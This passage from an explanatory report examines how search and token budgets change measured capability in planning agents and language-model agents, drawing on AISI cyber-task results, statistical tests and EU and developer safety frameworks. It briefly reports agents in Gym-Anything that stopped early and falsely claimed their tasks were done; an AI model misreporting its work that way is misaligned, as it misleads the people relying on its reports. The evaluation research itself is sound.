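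A simulator can also make an agent look more capable than it is by revealing hidden information, as it did in Ms. Pacman. It doesn't correct errors in the value function either. When Hamrick and colleagues tested Minipacman agents on unfamiliar mazes, scores began to fall at 3,125 simulations even when the agents planned with the simulator.

The simulator is still useful for finding out what a better model would add, provided it reveals no hidden information.

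### Using a more heavily trained agent as a stand-in

A tester who can't give an agent 100 times as much search may be able to test a better-trained agent with an ordinary search budget instead. Jones found that in Hex, ten times more training could replace about 15 times more search. At that rate, an agent with 50 times as much training should match the original with 100 times as much search.

The ratio may differ in other games, and even in Hex it describes the most efficient agents rather than any particular one. The tester should first check the ratio at budgets that both agents can run. For example, an agent with ten times the training should do about as well with 50 simulations as the original does with 750. If the original does better, the agent with more training is too weak to give an upper bound.

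Two networks in Braun's study show how testing a stronger network at a small budget could bound a weaker one's performance at a large budget. The smaller network has about 470,000 parameters and learned from data generated while training the main network, which is 13 times as large. The small network was rated 2,697 with 10,000 simulations and 2,873 with 100,000. The large network was rated 2,925 with only 1,000, so testing it at that budget would have given a roughly correct upper limit for the small network at 100,000, although the margins of error overlap. With 100 simulations, the large network was rated only 2,456, which would have been too low to serve as an upper limit.

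The method is most likely to fail for agents that gain an unusual amount from search. KLENT, the Go agent that trained without search, gained about 330 Elo more from search than AlphaZero did. An estimate from a stand-in chosen by Jones's ratio could be far too low for such an agent. The stand-in may also have different weaknesses, so testing it can't show how the original would do against an attacker.

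Usually only the developer can supply a stand-in, and 50 times as much training is expensive. But the developer may already have a larger or newer version of the agent that could serve as the stand-in, which would lower the cost.

### Known ceilings

Some tasks have a maximum score, which limits how much an agent can gain from more search. On Jones's Hex scale, where perfect play is 0, an agent rated −50 with 64 nodes can gain only about 50 points. In a robotic task, an agent that succeeds 82% of the time can gain at most 18 percentage points.

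This method requires no assumption about the shape of the curve, but it does require a ceiling that no agent can exceed. A human score doesn't qualify, since MuZero scored far above the human tester in many Atari games. Neither does the score of the strongest existing program, because a stronger one may follow. Even perfect play is only an approximate ceiling for an Elo rating. A perfect player wins every position that can be won, but in a lost position it may not choose the move most likely to trick a weaker opponent. A player that sets better traps could therefore score slightly higher against imperfect opponents.

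For small tasks, an evaluator can compute a ceiling on performance. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) compares its agents with two references. "True models, same planner" uses accurate hand-written models, but its search is limited and it can't see the full state. Agents with learned models sometimes beat it. "Optimal" sees the full state and plans exactly, so no agent can do better.

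A valid upper bound can still be too high to be useful. If an agent succeeds 40% of the time, knowing that its success rate can't exceed 100% barely helps an evaluator predict the effect of more search.

### Testing whether a larger budget adds anything

A tester may be able to run a larger budget on a limited number of episodes, and then has to decide whether any improvement is real. Li and colleagues developed a statistical test for a closely related question, whether a reduced budget does nearly as well as the full one. It works as follows:

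1. Run the agent with both budgets on the same episodes, with the same starting states and goals.
2. Count an episode as "rescued" if only the reduced budget succeeds, "broken" if only the full budget succeeds, and "unchanged" otherwise.
3. Calculate the probability that the full budget's true success rate is at most two points higher.
4. Accept the reduced budget if this probability is at least 95%, and reject it if the probability is 5% or less. Otherwise, run more episodes.

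The researchers check the results after 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 episodes. If a budget fails or remains undecided after 100, they try the next larger one.

To turn the test around, the tester treats the standard budget as the reduced one and compares it with the largest budget available. Each broken episode is now a gain from extra search, and each rescued episode is a loss. After $G$ gains, $L$ losses and $U$ unchanged episodes, the true proportions $p_G$, $p_L$ and $p_U$ have the probability distribution

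$$(p_G,\,p_L,\,p_U) \sim \text{Dirichlet}\left(G+\tfrac12,\; L+\tfrac12,\; U+\tfrac12\right)$$

The Dirichlet distribution describes uncertainty about proportions that add up to 1, and the halves represent a weak prior belief. The tester draws many samples from it and counts how often $p_G - p_L$ is at most the tolerance $\delta$. The larger budget probably adds no more than $\delta$ if this happens in at least 95% of samples, and probably adds more if it happens in 5% or fewer.

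An undecided result has to count as a possible gain. The table shows what an evaluator can establish from 100 episodes with a tolerance of two points. The true gain has a 95% probability of being below the upper limit.

| Gains | Losses | Observed gain (points) | Upper limit (points) | Does the larger budget add more than 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | probably not |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5.3 | undecided |
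| 12 | 10 | 2 | 9.7 | undecided |
| 6 | 13 | −7 | 0.2 | probably not |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | about 14 | probably |

The third and fourth rows are real results from Li and colleagues' tests of PRISM on Cube, which compared 300 and 600 sequences with 9,000. Going from 300 to 9,000 raised success by two points, but the true increase could be almost ten. When there are more than a few gains ($G$) and losses ($L$), the upper limit on the increase is roughly $(G - L + 1.6\sqrt{G+L})/n$, where $n$ is the number of episodes.

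A hundred episodes can therefore rule out a large improvement but usually not a small one. Suppose an agent succeeds equally often at two budgets, but its outcomes differ in 10% of episodes when both budgets are tested on the same episodes. A tester then needs about 680 episodes for an even chance of ruling out a two-percentage-point gain, and about 1,500 for an 80% chance. Testing the budgets on separate episodes would take about three times as many if the agent succeeds 80% of the time at both.

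The most favorable row also depends on the prior. If none of 100 episodes shows a gain, a standard calculation without a prior can only establish that fewer than 3% of episodes would show gains. Either result applies only to the two budgets tested and to similar episodes.

Checking the results repeatedly makes a false conclusion more likely, because each check is another chance for a lucky result. In two of four PRISM runs, Li and colleagues' method accepted a reduced budget after only 20 episodes, based on a probability of 95.6% each time. When the researchers later included all 100 episodes, the probabilities fell to 51.0% and 79.9%. They note that their 95% threshold doesn't guarantee a 5% error rate across all the budgets and checks.

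Robotics researchers have the same problem when they compare policies. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) found that repeating an ordinary test as results came in raised the false positive rate above the test's intended limit. It describes a sequential test that controls the error rate, and *AnyRank* (2026) extends this approach to ranking several policies. A simpler solution is to choose the number of episodes in advance and calculate the result once.

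### How large a budget should the evaluation cover?

The evaluation should cover the largest search budget a user could give one important decision, which may be far more than the tester can give every decision in a test. With the compute used for a 100-game match of 5,200 decisions, a user could give a single decision 5,200 times the tested budget.

A reasonable estimate is

$$\text{budget to cover} = \frac{\text{amount a user would spend on one decision}}{\text{current cost per simulation}} \times \text{expected efficiency gain}$$

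Braun's chess program, for example, can run 100,000 simulations in under five seconds on one consumer graphics card, and a computer with eight of these cards cost 72 cents an hour to rent. For 72 cents, a user could therefore run about 576 million simulations for one move, if the work divides perfectly among the cards and the search tree fits in memory.

This is 5,760 times the largest budget Braun tested, or about 12.5 more doublings. The last measured slope was 41 Elo per doubling, so if the gain per doubling keeps shrinking, the rating could reach at most about 3,770, before accounting for measurement error.

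Computation may also become faster while the agent is in use, through faster chips or better software, such as Li and colleagues' caching. Better search methods can reduce the time needed even more. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes new search rules for three small games. In Leduc poker, 100 simulations with the new rule gave better results than 1,000 with the standard one, and in Kuhn poker, 50 did. In Liar's Dice, the new rule was only slightly better when both used 1,000 simulations. *LePlanner* (2026) describes a trained planner that was 3 to 49 times as fast as CEM on four tasks and succeeded more often on all of them.

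These improvements may overlap, so multiplying them could overstate their combined effect. A tenfold allowance would raise the budget in the chess example to 5.8 billion simulations and add 137 Elo to the estimated limit. Because the rating grows with the logarithm of the budget, even a large error in the allowance changes that limit only moderately.

LePlanner also shows a limit of this approach. A better planner can score above the level where the old one flattens, so running the old planner at any multiple of its budget would not predict the new one's score. The tester has to consider new planners separately and test any that are available.

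### What a test report should state

A report on a planning agent should include:

- **The budgets tested**, in simulations or scored sequences, along with depth limits, parallel simulations, time per decision and how often the agent plans. On Push-T, the CEM planner in *LePlanner* succeeded 34% of the time when it replanned after every block of actions and 90% when it replanned after every five.
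- **The score at each budget**, with its margin of error and the number of episodes or games. A single overall score would hide whether the curve was still rising.
- **Gains, losses and unchanged episodes** between the standard and largest budgets, and when the tester decided to stop.
- **The largest budget that the evaluation covers**, with the assumed spending per decision, cost per simulation and efficiency gain.
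- **The estimated upper limit at that budget**, with the method and its assumption. For the agent in the invented case, the report could say "at most about 1,845 at 80,000 simulations, if each doubling adds no more than the one before".
- **Results with a true simulator, a stand-in or a different planner**, or a statement that the tester didn't try them.
- **Any known ceiling**, and why no agent can exceed it.
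- **Changes that would require a new test**, such as a more accurate world model, a new planner, further training or rounding the weights to fewer bits.

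## Do language-model agents show the same effect?

Language-model agents show the same effect on many tasks. With the same weights, they often solve more problems when a tester lets them use more computation, and some of the hardest tasks look impossible at the budgets testers commonly set. Testers usually measure computation in tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model reads or writes. A language model inside a tree search works much like a planner. But most language-model agents act as they go and see real results, so a larger budget also gives them more chances to try things and correct their mistakes.

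### Tree search around a language model

In *Latent Poincaré Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026) built an AlphaZero-style search around a language model that solves mathematics problems. In their system, LAPHA, a state is the conversation so far and an action is the whole next step of the solution. The search samples several candidate steps from the model, uses the probabilities the model gave them as the prior, and selects among them with nearly the same formula as MuZero. A small value function estimates how promising each partial solution is.

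After training the system, the researchers varied only the number of simulations. On the 2024 AIME, an American school competition with 30 problems, the accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from about 30% (roughly 9 problems) with 1 simulation to about 56% (roughly 17) with 128. Accuracy rose steeply up to between 4 and 16 simulations and then began to flatten, as it does for chess networks at much larger budgets.

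On OlympiadBench, another set of problems, 128 simulations raised the same model's accuracy only from 38% to 40%, so a tester who used only OlympiadBench would have seen almost no benefit from search. Xia and colleagues partly blame the training data, in which every answer was an integer, while Olympiad answers often contain roots or π. Training only on integer answers may have biased both the model's proposals and the value function.

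A simulation may also be less useful here than in Go, because a language model can word the same step in many ways. LAPHA periodically groups similar partial solutions and drops some from each group to avoid using the search budget on rewordings.

The gains from search could be somewhat inflated. In training, LAPHA checks each finished solution against the right answer and feeds the result back into the tree. The test-time search follows the training setup unless the researchers note otherwise. If it included this check, it used information that nobody has about an unsolved problem. However, LAPHA chooses its final answer without the check, by taking the finished solution with the highest estimated value.

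### Testing actions in a world model first

An office agent that may need to delete a customer's record can't try 16 approaches on a live system. Li, Inan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica*, let language agents rehearse in a simulator instead. The agent works through the task several times while the simulator predicts the system's response to each action. The agent then picks the attempt it considers most likely to succeed and carries out only that one.

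The simulator, AWM, is a language model. Before each prediction it can look up facts in the real system up to six times, but it can't change anything there. The researchers compared it with SIMIA, which predicts each response from a single written description. Averaged over three language models and eight groups of tasks, success with AWM rose from 48.2% with one candidate to 67.0% with 16. With SIMIA it rose from 13.2% to 22.8%, a gain about half as large in percentage points. This fits the pattern in planners, where errors in the model limit what search can add.

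The researchers tested a third simulator, which its developers had trained specifically to predict such responses, with only one of the language models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. With more candidates, average success rose from 31.4% to 48.9% using this simulator and from 44.6% to 61.3% using AWM. The trained simulator gave worse results at every budget, but results improved about as much with extra candidates, so a more accurate simulator doesn't always make extra search more valuable.

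Agents also succeeded more often on all three benchmarks when AWM used more computation within each prediction, by making four predictions of each response and combining them. By contrast, DeepJEPA's extra updates brought no clear gain in robotic tasks.

### What happens with more tokens

Most language agents work on a task in one long run instead of using tree search. They read files and execute commands until they finish, give up or reach a token limit. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied how this limit affects results.

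AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports tests in which agents looked for and exploited security weaknesses, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. For about 8% of the tasks, agents succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

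These totals include everything the model reads, and an agent rereads its history at every step. With a history of 100,000 tokens, 10 million tokens cover only about 100 more steps.

A later post, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, converts success rates into time horizons. If an agent has an 80% chance of completing tasks that take a human expert two hours, its 80% time horizon is two hours. Raising the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased the estimated horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. The larger budget also made progress look faster. For models released over the previous year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens, enough to shorten a doubling time of eight months to five.

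The 14-hour estimate is less certain than the overall increase. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the estimate is longer than any task it tested. According to the same post, success rates without the 2.5-million-token limit are too high for AISI to calculate time horizons.

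AISI attributes the steeper trend to newer models gaining more from extra tokens. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that the largest useful budget has grown over time, while the gain per token shows no consistent trend. Both can be right, because a model that keeps improving up to a larger budget gains more in total, even if each token helps no more than before.

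### Tasks on which more tokens hardly help

Extra tokens barely helped on HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions against criteria written by doctors. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, researchers from AISI and two universities report that going from 16,000 tokens to 10 million raised the average score by only 0.3 points. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and that an agent answering a medical question has no such check.

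Agents improved on HealthBench when they could submit several answers and the researchers counted the best one. The share of attempts that reached a good score rose by about 14 percentage points, and most of this gain came within three submissions. But to get this benefit, a user would have to know which answer was best. Scoring only the last answer gave lower results, because agents sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one.

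Larger budgets help on two software benchmarks, but less when the budget is already large. AISI reports that going from 1 million tokens to 10 million raised performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. Raising the budget above its usual level added only 1.3 percentage points on TerminalBench and 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with about 12 on both a mathematics benchmark and a test of expert knowledge. The gains were small because testers already allow up to 7.3 million tokens on TerminalBench and 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Chess networks likewise gained less from each doubling of search once they were already searching a lot.

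### When a test cuts a run off

Suppose an agent would solve a task after $T$ tokens, and the test allows at most $C$. If $T$ is no larger than $C$, the tester sees the solution and learns $T$. Otherwise, the tester learns only that $T$ is larger than $C$. Statisticians call this a censored observation, and *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) writes the recorded value as $\min\{T, C\}$. Medical researchers face the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive, because they know only that those patients survived at least until the end of the study.

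Counting every cut-off run as a failure assumes that the agent would never have succeeded, even with a higher limit. If an agent gives up on its own, a higher limit wouldn't have changed the result. A tester who records why each run ended can therefore work out how much a higher limit could matter.

The table does this for one set of runs from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, pooled over six models. After each answer, the researchers told the agent whether it was correct, and they stopped the run if the agent gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. The last column assumes that every run that ran out of tokens would eventually have succeeded.

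| Benchmark | Solved | Stopped for repeating an answer | Out of tokens | Highest possible success rate with more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 65.8% | 21.0% | 13.2% | 79.0% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 64.7% | 30.3% | 5.0% | 69.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 49.5% | 46.2% | 4.2% | 53.7% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 68.7% | 31.0% | 0.3% | 69.0% |

This upper limit requires no assumption about the shape of the curve, but it holds only for these runs under these rules. If the researchers had let agents continue after repeating an answer, some of those runs might have succeeded.

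Token limits affect long tasks most. In AISI's cyber tasks and a set of software tasks, the fewest tokens any agent needed to finish a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take to do it. One AISI test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so with a limit of 10 million, every model would have seemed unable to do it.

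AISI is therefore trying to define "minimum informative budgets", the point at which more computation no longer lets a model solve harder tasks. Below that point, a failure may reflect the budget limit rather than the model's ability. This is the same idea as raising a planner's budget until its performance curve flattens, and a flat stretch can be just as misleading here as it is for a planner.

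In its March post, AISI also suggests looking for the budget with the lowest cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This figure is high when the budget is too small for most tasks, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have no hope of succeeding.

However, the budget that uses the fewest tokens per success can be too small for a safety test. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If failed runs use their whole budget, each success takes about 40 million tokens at the smaller limit and at least 117 million at the larger one. But a tester who chose the smaller limit would measure only a sixth of the success rate the model might reach with the larger one.

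### What corresponds to simulations and depth?

The parts of a planner have only rough equivalents in an ordinary language agent:

| Planner | Language agent |
|---|---|
| Number of simulations | Number of tokens |
| Planning depth | Length of a single run |
| Breadth | Number of separate attempts |
| Error in the value function | Misjudging whether an answer is right or a task is finished |
| Error in the world model | Wrong expectations about what an action will do |

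A larger budget can be useless if an agent misjudges whether its task is finished. In *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026), agents that operated ordinary software often stopped early and wrongly claimed to be done. When a second model reviewed the work and pointed out what was missing, Gemini-3-Flash's success rate rose from 11.5% to 14.0%.

Like MuZero in Go, a language agent can benefit from a larger budget than it had in training. *FC-SWE* (2026) describes a programming agent that trained with at most two attempts per task. Its success rate was 52.8% with two attempts and 70.7% with eleven.

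Separate attempts also provide a standard for judging longer runs. Suppose an agent makes $n$ independent attempts at a task, a copy of it makes $m$, and whichever has the best single attempt wins. Every attempt is equally likely to be the best, so the agent wins with probability

$$\frac{n}{n+m}$$

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) rates language agents on an Elo scale, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. By the Elo formula, doubling the number of attempts adds 120 points, and making ten times as many adds 400. If doubling the length of a run adds less than 120 points, two short runs are better than one run twice as long, provided someone can tell which result is better.

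### Where the comparison with planners fails

A planner does all its searching before it acts, and its prediction errors build up with each imagined step. A language agent sees the real result of each action before it chooses the next, so it can correct a wrong expectation immediately.

*Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard programming tasks and found that the better of two methods depended on the token budget. With 1,000 tokens, taking the best of several answers solved 80% of the tasks, while revising one answer in response to feedback solved 58%. With 5,000 tokens, taking the best of several solved 78% and revising solved 93%. With 20,000, revising solved about 98%. A tester who compared the methods only at 1,000 tokens would have chosen the one that did worse at 5,000.

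Real actions, unlike imagined ones, may also be impossible to undo. A planner can discard a bad sequence of imagined actions, but an agent that has deleted a file it needs may be unable to recover, however many tokens it has left.

Scoring also makes the curves differ. In AISI's main results, a task stays solved after the first correct answer, so the success rate can't fall as the budget grows, whereas a planner's can.

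Language models can also do worse with more computation when only the final answer counts. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two small open models from 2025 on 60 AIME problems, with budgets of up to 16,000 tokens. Accuracy peaked at about 12,000 tokens and then declined. Each problem is worth 1.7 percentage points, so a small decline could be due to chance.

### The case for a fixed budget

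AISI has kept a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task to track progress on cyber tasks. It accepts that this understates what the best models can do, but the limit makes results comparable over time and keeps the tasks hard enough to distinguish between models. Even under this limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. AISI uses the same limit to compare open and closed models.

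METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI agents, considers a score at one budget sufficient if performance levels off early. It also points out that agents, like people, may work differently when they expect to have a day rather than a week. The start of a long run may therefore not show how the agent would have used a small budget. METR recommends telling agents their budget.

Cost is another reason for a limit, though a weak one for some tests. Attempts with up to 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average, so five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost around $3,550 per model. Longer tasks can cost far more, and some models have used up to a billion tokens on a single task. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that reduces costs by ending tests once the estimates are precise enough.

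A fixed budget can also be realistic, since many users won't spend much on one task. Results at small budgets show what people with few resources could do with a model, including people who want to misuse it.

The main reply is that one set of runs can provide both the comparable score and the rest of the curve, because a run with 50 million tokens also shows whether the agent had succeeded by 2.5 million. Agents may behave differently when they know their budget, and testers can add a few short runs to check.

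A fixed budget can also make a slower agent look less capable. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) calls such a budget "an arbitrary operating point". In its tests, allowing more time closed most of the gap between Codex and Terminus-2, two programs for running language models as agents, so most of the apparent difference in ability was a difference in speed.

Realism can also justify a much larger budget. According to lecture slides from Stanford (2026), safety evaluations typically use less than $100 of computation, while a state could easily spend $10 million, which is 100,000 times as much, or nearly 17 doublings. Brown argues in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* that developers' safety frameworks should account for realistic use at such budgets. A test with a small fixed budget is reasonable for tracking progress, but a safe result is weak evidence that a well-funded attacker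 couldn't do something dangerous with the model.

### What the EU code and developers' frameworks ask for

In July 2025, the European Commission released a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) calls for assessments of serious risks to include "the computing resources available at inference time", as far as developers can reasonably foresee them.

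An appendix on testing requires developers who sign the code to use methods that avoid underestimating a model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). These methods must match both the model's expected use and the abilities of people who might misuse it, and adapting test-time compute is one of the examples. Neither passage names a budget, but a $100 test would be hard to justify under this wording if a plausible attacker could spend millions of dollars.

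OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In a passage quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says it regards any single round of capability testing as a lower bound. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that a new version was on the way, so the wording may change.

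Some rules depend on how much computation a developer used rather than on test results. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models subject to the AI Act, relies on legal compute thresholds. A threshold that counts only training computation can miss a model that makes up for less training by using more computation when it runs. MIRI estimates that a language model trained with a tenth of the computation needs about 25 times as much at test time to match the original. For Jones's Hex agents, the figure was about 15 times.
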